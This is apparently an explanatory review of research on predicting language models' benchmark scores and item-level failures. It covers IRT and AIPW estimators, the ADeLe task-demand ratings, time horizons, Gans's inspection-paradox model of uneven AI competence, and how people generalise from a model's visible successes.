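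The two methods start with very different information, which helps explain why predicting failures works from one mathematics benchmark to another but not from one scenario to another. Shang and colleagues' network learns from the text of a single scenario, so after training on questions about facts, it has no examples from which to learn what makes an equation hard. The mathematics study uses the same 35 labels for all three benchmarks. The labels identify counting problems in both MMLU and MATH, for example, and models that do badly on those problems in MMLU will probably do badly on them in MATH. Neither study tested labels that apply to very different kinds of task, as the ADeLe paper does with its ratings of what each item demands.

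Success rates on whole tasks are easier to predict than failures on single items, and researchers have been trying to predict them for longer. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) found that overall performance on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and on MMLU rises fairly smoothly with the computation used in training. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) studied individual tasks, using 56,143 results from BIG-bench that covered 313 tasks and 51 models from six families, such as GPT-3 and PaLM. They trained a neural network to predict a score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

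When Ye and colleagues held back results at random, the network's predictions explained more than 95% of the variance, with a typical error below 5 percentage points. This test was easy because, to predict a model's score on a task with two worked examples in the prompt, the network could often use the same model's scores on that task with one example and with three. In a harder test, they held back all of a model family's results on a group of tasks, but kept the family's results on other tasks and other families' results on that group. The variance explained fell to 86%, so the unexplained share rose from about 5% to 14%. That would raise a typical error from 5 points to about 8 if the scores were equally spread out in both tests.

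*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats prediction as a separate problem when the model being evaluated has no results on the task but other models do. BenchPress and Kearns's tests on left-out subtasks also address this problem.

The largest study of this kind is *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026). It ran 65 models on all 109,564 items in 163 tasks, including mathematics, coding, reading comprehension and business questions. In each of 20 rounds, the researchers fitted an IRT model to the complete results of 55 models. They then gave the other ten models a few items from some of the tasks and predicted their scores on 112 other tasks.

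The IRT model has one general ability that affects every item and two abilities that affect some items more than others. After each answer, a program picks the item that should most reduce the uncertainty of the forecasts. With only 16 items, the average error on the 112 tasks was below 7 percentage points.

The paper also contains results for predicting a task from items of that same task, which show what distance costs.

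| Items answered | Same task, adjusted average | Same task, IRT model | Other tasks, IRT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.5 | 5.5 | just under 7 |
| 128 | 4.1 | 3.4 | just under 6 |

The figures are average errors in percentage points. The adjusted average combines the model's own results with the average of other models on the task, much like partial pooling. Sixteen well-chosen items from other tasks gave a better forecast than the adjusted average of 16 items from the task itself. With 128 items, the task's own items gave a clearly better forecast. Some of the error in all three columns is unavoidable because the scores treated as true come from only 128 items per task. At a success rate of 70%, chance can shift such a score by about 3 points on average.

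Items from other tasks work so well because the 55 fitted models had already answered every item in the 112 tasks, so the IRT model included an estimate of each item's difficulty. A company that has no results from any model on a new kind of task couldn't use the method in this form. Krumdick and colleagues also note that most of their tasks are short and have clear right answers. Predictions for long projects or extended conversations could be much worse.

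They found that several abilities predict better than one only when there is enough data. With 16 items, an IRT model with one ability did about as well as a model with three. With 128 items, the three-ability model was more accurate on every task in the comparison. Narrow categories involve the same trade-off between finer detail and the data needed to support it.

The second is that, for a fixed number of items, forecasts for new tasks generally improved when the items came from more tasks. Similarly, Ye and colleagues found that the 24 tasks of BIG-bench Hard predicted performance on the remaining BIG-bench tasks no better than 16 tasks picked at random. A score on a broad mixture of tasks can therefore predict performance on an unfamiliar task better than an equally precise score in one narrow category.

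Variety can also save money, because tasks differ in cost. One question about errors in tables cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as a question about world religions. When the program took cost into account, the amount of text a model had to process for an average error of 7 points fell from 141,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 22,000. Always choosing the cheapest items worked much less well, because many of them gave little information about a model's abilities.

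### Models stronger than those already tested

So far, the predicted models were mostly similar to those used to fit the predictor. In practice, people most want forecasts for a new model that may be better than all earlier ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt simulated this by fitting their methods to the weakest half of the models on each benchmark and predicting the scores of the top 30%. Each new model again answered 50 items.

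| Method | Average error, similar models | Average error, stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 samples | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| IRT combined with representative items | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The two methods that did best on similar models were off by about 13 points on stronger ones, nearly three times as much as the plain average. With 200 items, regression was still off by 11.1 points, while the plain average's error fell to 2.0. A likely reason is that regression was fitted only to weak models' total scores, so it pulls the forecast for a strong model down towards them.

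The only method that beat the plain average in both situations was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which Zhang, Dorner and Hardt adapted from other areas of statistics. It uses the older models' results to predict the new model's result on every item, but relies on these predictions only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample:

forecast = sample average + (1 − n/N) × (predicted average on the other items − predicted average on the sample)

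Here n is the number of items in the sample and N the number in the benchmark. Suppose a new model gets 70% of 50 items right, from a benchmark of 1,000. The program predicts 66% for these 50 items and 60% for the other 950, which suggests that the sample is easier than the rest. The forecast is 70 + 0.95 × (60 − 66) = 64.3%. If the program underestimates the new model and its predictions are 10 points lower on every item, it predicts 56% and 50%. The difference is still 6 points, so the forecast doesn't change.

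The improvement is small, however, and it shrinks when the new model is unlike the older ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measured similarity by how much more often two models succeed or fail on the same items than their scores would produce by chance. Two models that each score 80% would agree on 68% of items by chance. If they agree on 84%, which is halfway between 68% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. For nearly every method except the plain average, errors tended to be larger for models less similar to the older ones.

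For similar models, the plain average of 100 random items was off by 3.3 points on average across the 19 benchmarks in Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's results, compared with 2.7 for the best method with 50 items. This doesn't support their claim that the plain average beats all the other methods, even for similar models, if it gets twice as many items. For stronger models, the plain average of 100 items did beat every method with 50, with an error of 3.1 points.

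These results also limit what the other studies can support. Shang and colleagues and Zhang, Gong and colleagues predicted results on new items for models they had used to fit their predictors. Krumdick and colleagues did hold models back, but chose them at random, so the predictors had usually been fitted to both weaker and stronger models. They also tried Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not in their collection, on 16 tasks and found no significant loss of prediction accuracy when it used its reasoning mode. One model is too few to show that the 7-point error would hold for a model that outperforms all the others. Anyone who needs a new model's success rate in a category should still test it on a random sample of items from that category, and use older models' results only to correct the average.

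### Predictions by distance

The rows run from the nearest tasks to the most distant. The results apply to models similar to those already tested, except where the table mentions stronger models.

| New task | Which model does better | Success rate | Which items a model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from the same benchmark | Good forecasts, better than from average accuracy alone (Shang and colleagues) | Off by about 3 points with 50 items, but by 4 or more for stronger models (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt) | AUC of about 0.85 in mathematics (Zhang, Gong and colleagues) |
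| Another benchmark in the same subject | Median rank correlation of 0.66 for single abilities (Zhang, Gong and colleagues) | Not tested in these studies | AUC of about 0.79 to 0.84 in mathematics (Zhang, Gong and colleagues) |
| A different task that other models have tried | Not tested in these studies | Off by just under 7 points with 16 items (Krumdick and colleagues); 86% of variance explained (Ye and colleagues) | Not reported separately |
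| A different task with no results from any model | Some transfer, depending on the pair of scenarios (Shang and colleagues) | Not tested in these studies | Close to chance (Shang and colleagues) |

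## Do descriptions of task demands predict better than subject labels?

A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 scores 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH (a set of olympiad problems), 59.1% on the science questions of GPQA, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* that all four tests supposedly measure mathematical reasoning. Under that label, the model's score could be anything from 13% to 91%, because the label doesn't specify how much reasoning an item takes or what else it requires.

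Zhou and colleagues propose a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which rates every item on how much of each listed ability it requires. These ratings form the item's demand profile. A claim about a model then gives its level on each ability scale instead of its percentage in a subject. Most of the evidence for ADeLe concerns predicting which items a model will fail, including items from tasks that no model has tried. Shang and colleagues' predictions fell close to chance on such tasks.

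### How ADeLe works

1. The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each describing six levels of one demand, from 0 (not needed) to 5 and above.
2. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings.
3. Fifteen models answered all the items. For each model and each scale, the researchers estimated the level at which the model succeeds half the time.
4. For each model, they trained a program to predict from an item's ratings whether the model would solve it.

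Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover everyday knowledge and knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences. The last two cover other things that make an item harder, namely how unusual it is and how long a competent person would need for it. A 19th number, which doesn't correspond to an ability, gives the chance that a guess would be wrong.

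A level is supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people can solve an item at each level as at the level below, so almost anyone can solve one at level 1 and about one person in a thousand can solve one at level 4. Zhou and colleagues have not yet calibrated the levels against real people.

One of the rated items is a medical calculation about a 58-year-old man. It is rated 5 for applied science, 4 for natural science, 3 each for logic and reading comprehension, and only 2 for working with quantities. By these ratings, most of the difficulty is in the medicine, though the phrase "medical calculation" might suggest it is in the arithmetic.

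To estimate a model's level on one scale, the researchers use only items on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. Unlike a percentage, a level is meant to stay the same when the mix of easy and hard items changes. For example, Llama 3.1 405B has a level of 4.3 in natural science and solved 62% of the 3,785 items behind that estimate. Repeating the level-5 items among them 500 times would lower its average to below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its estimated level, would stay the same.

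### Maya's notebooks on the scales

A typical GSM8K problem has a demand of 2 for quantitative reasoning, 1 for logical reasoning and 0 for abstraction. Suppose Maya's question gets the same ratings and an olympiad problem gets 5, 5 and 4. The small Qwen model has levels of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 on the same three scales. In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues compare a level with a demand using the one-ability formula of item response theory, with the level as the ability, the demand as the difficulty, and the discrimination fixed at 1.

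| Scale | Model's level | Maya's question | Chance | Olympiad problem | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.5 | 2 | 92% | 5 | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 4.3 | 1 | 96% | 5 | 33% |
| Abstraction | 4.2 | 0 | 99% | 4 | 55% |

Zhou and colleagues then average the chances using a geometric mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest values. The result is 96% for Maya's question and 41% for the olympiad problem. The full version averages all 19 numbers. A lower quantitative level would lower the forecast. If the model's level fell to 3, it would meet the quantitative demand of Maya's question 73% of the time, and at level 1 it would do so 27% of the time.

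The two forecasts are in the right order, but the 41% forecast is far above the model's actual 13.3% on the hard OlymMATH problems. The full formula has the same weakness. At its best setting, its average AUC on the battery is 0.76, but its forecasts are off by about 11 percentage points on average.

The paper's main results therefore come from the program in step 4, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It learns directly from the item ratings and the model's past successes and failures, without using the 18 levels in the model's ability profile. Its accuracy is good evidence for the ratings, but only indirect evidence for those levels.

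### How well the ratings predict failures

Zhou and colleagues tested the random forest on new items from tasks it had seen, then on unseen tasks, then on unseen benchmarks. Each model's predictor learned only from that model's results, so it had no information from other models about how hard a new task was. The AUCs for seen and unseen tasks come from the preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Those for unseen benchmarks come from a repeat of the experiment in which DeepSeek-V3, instead of GPT-4o, rated the items.

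| Model | Accuracy on the battery | AUC, seen tasks | AUC, unseen tasks | AUC, unseen benchmarks (DeepSeek-V3's ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 10% | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 75% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 77% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
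| o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Averaged over all 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones, the AUC with GPT-4o's ratings is 0.84 for seen tasks, 0.81 for unseen tasks and 0.75 for unseen benchmarks. The forecasts are also well calibrated, with predicted and actual success rates differing on average by about 1 percentage point on seen tasks, 2 on unseen tasks and 4 on unseen benchmarks.

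The researchers compared the ratings with two predictors that use an item's text. One represents each item as the average of its word vectors from GloVe, a 2014 method. The other is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they fine-tuned to predict successes.

| Predictor | AUC, seen tasks | AUC, unseen tasks | Calibration error, seen tasks | Calibration error, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
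| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1 point | 2 points |
| Word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 3 points | 5 points |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 4 points | 8 points |

On unseen benchmarks, both text predictors lost much more accuracy than the ratings did. Once the ratings exist, using them also takes little compute. The random forest took about 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuning took about 300 hours on a graphics processor.

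The word vectors are a weak baseline because averaging them discards word order. The fine-tuned Llama is a stronger one, and it came within 0.02 of the ratings on unseen tasks. It learned from dozens of tasks, whereas each of Shang and colleagues' predictors learned from only one scenario, so much of the improvement over their results may come from the variety of the training items rather than the rubrics.

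### How much of this is plain difficulty?

The benchmarks in the battery differ widely in difficulty. GPT-4o scores 27% on a set of chemistry tasks and 99% on date arithmetic. A predictor can therefore raise its AUC on the whole battery by separating hard benchmarks from easy ones, even if it can't distinguish between items within a benchmark. Based on GPT-4o's published scores on the 20 benchmarks, and assuming the benchmarks were equally large, a predictor that used only GPT-4o's average score on each item's benchmark would have an AUC of about 0.81. The demand ratings reach 0.88. They add information on familiar benchmarks, but much less than a comparison with 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, suggests. Labels for the 63 separate tasks would probably narrow the gap further.

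A benchmark's name is useless when the model has no results on it, so unseen benchmarks are the fairer test of whether demands carry over. Zhou and colleagues tried several simpler descriptions there, again with GPT-4o as the rater:

- a single rating of difficulty from 1 to 5
- six kinds of task, such as summarising, technical assistance and finding information, from a taxonomy by Miller and Tang
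- Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals into six levels, from knowledge to evaluation

| What the predictor knows about an item | AUC, seen tasks | AUC, unseen tasks | AUC, unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Kind of task | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Kind of task and difficulty | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
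| Bloom level | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Bloom level and difficulty | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

(The supplement's captions for the two unseen conditions appear to be swapped, judging by the ADeLe results quoted in them.)

On an unseen benchmark, the kind of task predicts performance barely better than guessing. GPT-4o's rating of how hard an item looks scores 0.70, four fifths of the way from chance to the full profile's 0.75. Most of the improvement therefore comes from including difficulty at all, and splitting it into 18 demands adds less. The split helps more on unseen tasks, where the full profile scores 0.81 and GPT-4o's rating scores 0.70.

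None of these alternatives is a subject label, and none combines a label such as "chemistry", "law" or "algebra" with a difficulty rating, although that is the obvious improvement on how benchmarks report results today. ADeLe's five knowledge scales work somewhat like subject labels with levels attached, so a short list of subjects and one difficulty rating might predict almost as well as the full profile.

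Zhou and colleagues' study also lacks a baseline for shared difficulty, as did Zhang, Gong and colleagues' study of mathematics. A suitable baseline for each model's predictor would be one trained on the other 14 models. Zhou and colleagues did train a single predictor on all the models, with each model's name as an additional input. Its AUCs of 0.84, 0.81 and 0.74 nearly matched those of the separate predictors, but the experiment doesn't show how much the names contributed.

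### Newer models and agents

Models that reason at length before answering, such as o1, were much harder to predict on unseen benchmarks than on seen tasks. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, the AUC for predicting o1's performance fell from 0.84 to 0.67, while the AUC for Llama 3.1 405B fell from 0.86 to 0.81. This suggests that current models, which are much stronger than o1, may also be hard to predict on unseen benchmarks.

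Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items. The best models in the study succeed fairly often even at level 5, so there are too few failures to learn what makes them fail. Some estimated levels are above 5, where the battery has no items, so those estimates come from extending a curve.

Grading errors also matter more when a model fails fewer items. In a check of 100 graded answers, 98% of the grades were right. If the other 2% were all correct answers marked wrong, they would make up an eighth of o1's failures, but half the failures of a model marked wrong on 4% of the items. No description of an item's demands could predict these grading errors.

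The battery also consists of text questions whose answers a program can check. It has no long projects, no images and hardly any tasks in which a model acts and then responds to what happens. In an essay on the method, the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version and asks other researchers to help extend the scales. Until someone tests such an extension, the AUCs above apply only to question answering by models released between 2023 and early 2025.

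### Retrieval and reasoning in MMLU

Descriptions of task demands don't always predict performance better than subject labels. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) looked for the demands that make MMLU questions hard. They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 1,000 open models and calculated nine features of its text. Some features, such as rare words and the share of names, are proxies for retrieval, while others, such as the longest chain of logical or mathematical operations, are proxies for reasoning.

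Paquin and Jain argue that MMLU's total score mainly reflects fact retrieval and that its subject groups don't match what the questions require. MMLU's designers count college biology as science and mathematics (STEM) even though it takes a lot of recall, while formal logic, which requires chains of inference, is placed outside STEM. In business ethics and high-school macroeconomics, also outside STEM, difficulty depends strongly on features of the text. But a single subject may have only about 100 questions for estimating the effects of nine features, and Paquin and Jain treat their results for individual subjects as descriptive.

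They also measured how much of the variation in difficulty each kind of information predicts on questions held back from the analysis.

| Information about the question | Variation in difficulty predicted |
|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.6% |
| Nine text features | 3.3% |
| Subject label | 13.5% |
| A language model's numerical representation of the text | 12.7% |
| That representation and the subject label | 16.0% |

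The subject label predicts difficulty about four times as well as the nine features. The label works because a question tends to be about as hard as others in its subject. The features do worse because counting words and names cannot measure how obscure a fact is. ADeLe's rater reads the question and can judge obscurity, so these results are stronger evidence against crude measures of demand than against rubrics. They also show that a subject label can contain information that a program fails to extract from the question's text.

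The evidence for separate retrieval and reasoning abilities in models is modest. Paquin and Jain estimate a correlation of 0.965 between ability in STEM subjects and ability in the rest. If abilities follow a bell curve, the two groups of subjects would rank about one pair of models in twelve differently. Of the 50 models with the highest total scores, 22% are not among the top 50 in STEM, which Paquin and Jain present as a problem for anyone choosing a model for reasoning. But random groups of subjects of a similar size leave out 22.4% on average, so STEM scores differ from total scores no more than scores on a random group would.

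### Task length as a single scale

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a task's demand by how long the task takes a person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, such as 50%. This resembles an ADeLe level expressed in minutes and hours. The ADeLe Team compares the time horizon to its own scale for how long an item takes, but notes that METR measured the times, in areas such as software engineering where that was feasible, while ADeLe relies on a rubric.

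Length makes a task harder even if no single step is hard. Suppose a model gets simple additions right 97% of the time and the task is to get every addition in a list right. It succeeds on 74% of lists of ten and 22% of lists of fifty. Its success rate drops to 50% at about 23 additions. If each addition takes a person 10 seconds, the model's time horizon is just under 4 minutes.

Now suppose that the same model is right 99% of the time on steps of another kind, which also take 10 seconds each. It can do about 69 of them before its success rate drops to half, so its horizon there is more than 11 minutes. The small difference in reliability per step triples the horizon. "This model can do ten-minute tasks" would be true only in the second domain, so a time horizon needs to come with a task category as well as a success rate.

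ADeLe provides a rough test of how well length predicts performance. Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on only three ratings: length, unusualness and the difficulty of guessing. Its AUC was 0.74 on seen tasks and 0.64 on unseen benchmarks, compared with 0.84 and 0.75 when they used all the ratings. Length alone is unlikely to do better than the three together. Among all the ratings, length ranked seventh in importance for Llama models, tenth for OpenAI's, and outside the top ten for the R1-distilled models.

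These results probably understate the value of length for agents. Most of the battery's items are short questions, and a scale that runs from seconds to days can better separate easy tasks from hard ones. Ho and colleagues found that models' time horizons closely track general capability, as measured by their index. The time horizon may therefore be useful for judging which of two models is stronger overall, but not for predicting which tasks of a given length either will fail.

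### Ability profiles at work

Prunty and colleagues applied the approach to jobs in August 2026. They wrote rubrics for 18 capabilities in four families: memory, control of attention and goals, understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative skills. They estimated the capability profiles of six AI systems from benchmark items rated with these rubrics. They also asked 410 employees in six occupational domains how important each capability is for their work, and combined these ratings with the profiles to score how well a system suits a task.

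Ideally, the researchers would have rated the workplace tasks with the same rubrics. But employees can't rate every instance of everything they do, and most jobs have no collection of tasks for a program to rate. So the study has levels for the AI systems but only weights for the work, and a weighted average can hide a missing ability. Suppose a task needs level 4 in both working memory and understanding other people, and employees consider the two equally important.

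| | Working memory | Understanding others | Weighted score | Meets both demands? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System Q | 5 | 3 | 4 | No |
| System R | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes |

The scores don't distinguish these systems, although only one is likely to do the task reliably. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend using the scores to choose what to try in a pilot. They checked that their method recovers the known abilities of simulated agents, which tests the measurement but not how well the scores predict success at work.

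They found that the AI systems differed more between capabilities than between model families, so a system's capability profile is more informative than its maker's name. However, the employees' answers converged on a shared core of capabilities. If most work gets similar weights, a given system will get similar scores for most work, and those scores will be of limited help in deciding which jobs to hand over. The capabilities also leave out specialist skills by design, although specialist knowledge may determine whether a system can do a particular task.

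### Can a language model rate the items?

Prunty and colleagues argue that using a language model to judge what language models find hard is not circular, because the model only applies a rubric that contains human judgement. Zhou and colleagues checked the model's ratings against human ratings. Five co-authors rated 50 items for each scale, with three people rating each item, and settled larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. This is reassuring, though people who helped to create the method may interpret its rubrics more similarly than outsiders would.

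Swapping the rater is a stronger test. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, the average AUCs were 0.84, 0.81 and 0.74, almost the same as with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model on seen tasks. Ratings from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters predicted less well, with AUCs of 0.80, 0.76 and 0.71. The method therefore needs a capable rater, but the rater doesn't have to be GPT-4o. It is unclear how well any rater can judge items that are too hard for it to solve. The human raters also reported trouble judging items outside their expertise.

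### Does the choice of scales matter?

The scales draw on research on human and animal minds as well as AI, and their levels refer to how many people could solve an item. Fang and colleagues observed that LLMs don't follow the human order of difficulty, so a model that fails at level 2 might find a level-4 item easy. Zhou and colleagues answer that they don't assume humans and AI systems have the same structure of abilities. The random forest doesn't depend on that assumption either, since it can learn that a model does well on items that people find hard. The objection applies more to the ability profiles, which rely on success falling as the level rises. On items where spatial reasoning was the highest demand, failures did not increase with level, though the battery has few such items.

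The scales also overlap. Ratings for abstraction correlate above 0.8 with ratings on two other scales, and items that need logic often need several other abilities too. Zhou and colleagues count two scales as distinct if an item could require a lot of one ability and little of the other, however strongly the scales correlate in today's benchmarks. Keeping them separate could show that a future model is strong in one ability and weak in the other, which a merged scale would miss. But the overlap makes it hard to tell which demand caused a particular failure.

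Far fewer scales predict performance nearly as well. Zhou and colleagues also trained random forests on 11 broader scales and on the six most informative ratings.

| Ratings used | AUC, seen tasks | AUC, unseen tasks | AUC, unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| 11 broader scales | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| Six most informative | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |

The finer scales help most on familiar tasks, and their advantage almost disappears on unseen benchmarks. The six scales include logical reasoning, knowledge of formal science, and recognising what one does and doesn't know. Because the researchers picked these six using the same battery, the results slightly overstate how well they predict performance. The ranking of the scales also differs between model families.

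The ADeLe Team goes further and says that the initial choice of taxonomy matters little if researchers then fit a predictive model, because the fitting shows which dimensions are useful for a given model and set of tasks. It contrasts this with a set of scales from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which experts assign levels to AI systems without item-level results. The similar AUCs for six, 11 and 19 ratings support the team's view when the taxonomies being compared all consist of graded scales of demand. But the kinds of task and Bloom's levels went through the same fitting and reached AUCs of only 0.56 and 0.58 on unseen benchmarks. Although a random forest can ignore scales it doesn't need, it can't recover differences in difficulty that the taxonomy leaves out.

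## How fine must a claim be for the decision that rests on it?

Suppose a company is deciding whether a model should answer its customers' emails. Four fifths of the emails ask for refunds, and the model answers 95% of those correctly. The rest are contract disputes, and it answers half of those correctly, so its overall success rate is 86%. If a correct answer saves the company 5 dollars and a wrong one costs it 40, the model has to be right about 89% of the time to be worth using.

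A manager who knew only the overall rate would turn the model down, because it would lose 1.30 dollars per email, but knowing both rates would lead the manager to give it the refund requests and gain 2.75 dollars on each. Dividing refunds further, into online purchases (96%) and shop purchases (94%), would change nothing, since both rates are above the 89% threshold. A claim is fine enough for delegation when dividing the work further would not move any part of it across the threshold. Staff or software must also be able to recognise the categories before the model answers.

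The choice between models also depends on which emails the company plans to delegate. A second model that gets 90% of refunds and 80% of disputes right has the better overall rate, 88%. But the company would earn only 50 cents per refund email with it, so a company that delegates only refunds should pick the first model.

This company needs two of the four kinds of prediction that people want from capability claims: which of two models performs better, and how often each succeeds in a few subcategories. Someone judging whether a model is dangerous needs to know its highest success rate on any seriously harmful kind of task, which neither an overall success rate nor a ranking provides.

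### Gans's bridge

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, presents an economic model in which tasks lie along a line and the AI has the right answer at scattered points. Between two neighbouring points, it draws a straight line from one answer to the other. Its expected error is zero at the points and largest halfway between them. The paper analyses a user who knows how good the AI is on average but not where the points are.

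Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. The planks between them sag, and longer spans sag more. Half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends only a fifth of the walk on short spans. The average span under the walker's feet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A walker who can accept an average of up to 6 metres should stay off this bridge, even though the engineer's figure of 5 metres makes it look safe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox, which also explains why passengers who arrive at random times wait longer for a bus than the average gap between buses would suggest.

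In Gans's model, the average squared error inside a gap is one sixth of the gap's length. If a benchmark counts every gap once while users' tasks fall evenly along the line, then

error users meet / error on the benchmark = 1 + CV²

where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV is 3/5 and the ratio is 1.36, the same as 6.8 to 5. With equal gaps the ratio is 1, and with randomly scattered points it is 2. A company that adopts an AI because it just passes on the benchmark may therefore leave its staff with a tool that does more harm than good.

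A finer claim helps because it lets users choose when to rely on the AI. A walker who can see the pylons can use the 2-metre spans and avoid the others, just as the company gave the model its refund requests and kept the disputes. Gans shows that access to the AI has some value for a user who can choose in this way, even when relying on it for everything would lose money.

Larger models shrink the gaps without necessarily making them more even. Twice as many pylons could give spans of 1 and 4 metres, which average 2.5 metres for the engineer and 3.4 for the walker, so the ratio is still 1.36. Whether this matters depends on how wide a span the walker will accept. Someone who accepts 6 metres can now cross without checking the spans, but the engineer's average would still mislead someone who accepts only 3.

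Where a developer adds knowledge also matters. In a stretch with one 8-metre span and one 2-metre span, a new pylon in the middle of the longer span lowers the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, while one in the middle of the shorter span lowers it only to 6.6. Either way, the three resulting spans average 3.3 metres, so a benchmark that counts each span once would give the developer the same score.

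### Which assumptions carry the result

Gans's argument is purely theoretical, and its assumptions do different amounts of work.

- **Tasks fall evenly along the line, and the benchmark counts each gap once.** The difference between 5 and 6.8 depends entirely on this. A benchmark that drew its items from users' actual tasks would give 6.8 directly.
- **Known points are scattered at random.** This makes the ratio exactly 2. Any uneven spacing gives some difference.
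- **The correct answer varies along the line like a random walk.** This makes error grow in proportion to the gap. The inspection paradox itself doesn't need it.
- **Larger models have more points, but the pattern of gaps stays the same.** Without this, growth could make a model more even or less even.

The first assumption is the most doubtful. Developers have good reason to train models on the tasks people bring most often, which would make the models stronger on those tasks. The average user could then do better than the benchmark average. In the email example, counting refunds and disputes equally gives 72.5%, but the company would see 86% because most of its emails are of the kind the model handles well. Users would do worse than the benchmark average, as Gans argues, only if weak categories make up a larger share of the work than of the benchmark. Either way, a buyer can avoid the error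 by weighting the category scores by their own mix of tasks.

### Learning where a model works

Users can also learn by trial where a model is reliable. Gans treats this as mapping the model's errors, where each checked answer also gives some information about similar tasks. In a narrow workflow with fixed templates, a few checks are informative about most of the tasks. Open-ended tasks differ from one another in many more ways, so each check applies to a smaller share of them.

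Gans derives an upper bound on the user's remaining uncertainty after a given number of checks and calls it a speed limit on learning. But the bound guarantees a minimum pace if the user always checks where they are least sure, and doesn't rule out faster learning. Gans's argument about people who avoid risky tasks is better supported. If they use the model only where they already trust it, and learn only about similar tasks, they won't notice when a new version becomes good at something else. Even a vague claim that the new version is "better at contracts" may give them a useful reason to run a test.

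A model's own confidence could be a cheaper way to predict which tasks it will solve. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. All the models overestimated their success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Such estimates may help a company decide which answers to check first, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a task meets a fixed threshold such as 89%, unless someone first corrects them against actual results.

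### What people infer from seeing a model succeed

Most people guess what else a model can do from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses on questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised the estimate.

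For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the two questions usually seemed related. In examples from a program trained on the survey, a wrong answer in chemistry lowered confidence about a question on metabolism, but a right answer about a television comedy had no effect on confidence in arithmetic. Failures also changed more minds than successes. The program's average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

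People's categories only partly match the benchmarks' categories. Vafa and colleagues tried to predict whether a person would revise an estimate, and scored the predictions by AUC.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whether the first answer was right | 0.60 |
| That, and whether both questions came from the same task | 0.69 |
| Whether the first answer was right, and the text of both questions | 0.81 |

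The task label helps, but people evidently also respond to similarities and differences that it doesn't capture.

These guesses can be badly wrong. When Llama-2 70B correctly worked out where one footballer ended up after a series of position swaps, people became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question, which it then failed. Vafa and colleagues also describe how a better model can lead to worse results. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The first model never fails because its users give it only arithmetic. Users of the second may conclude that it can do all mathematics, and if they divide their questions equally among the three topics, it fails a third of them.

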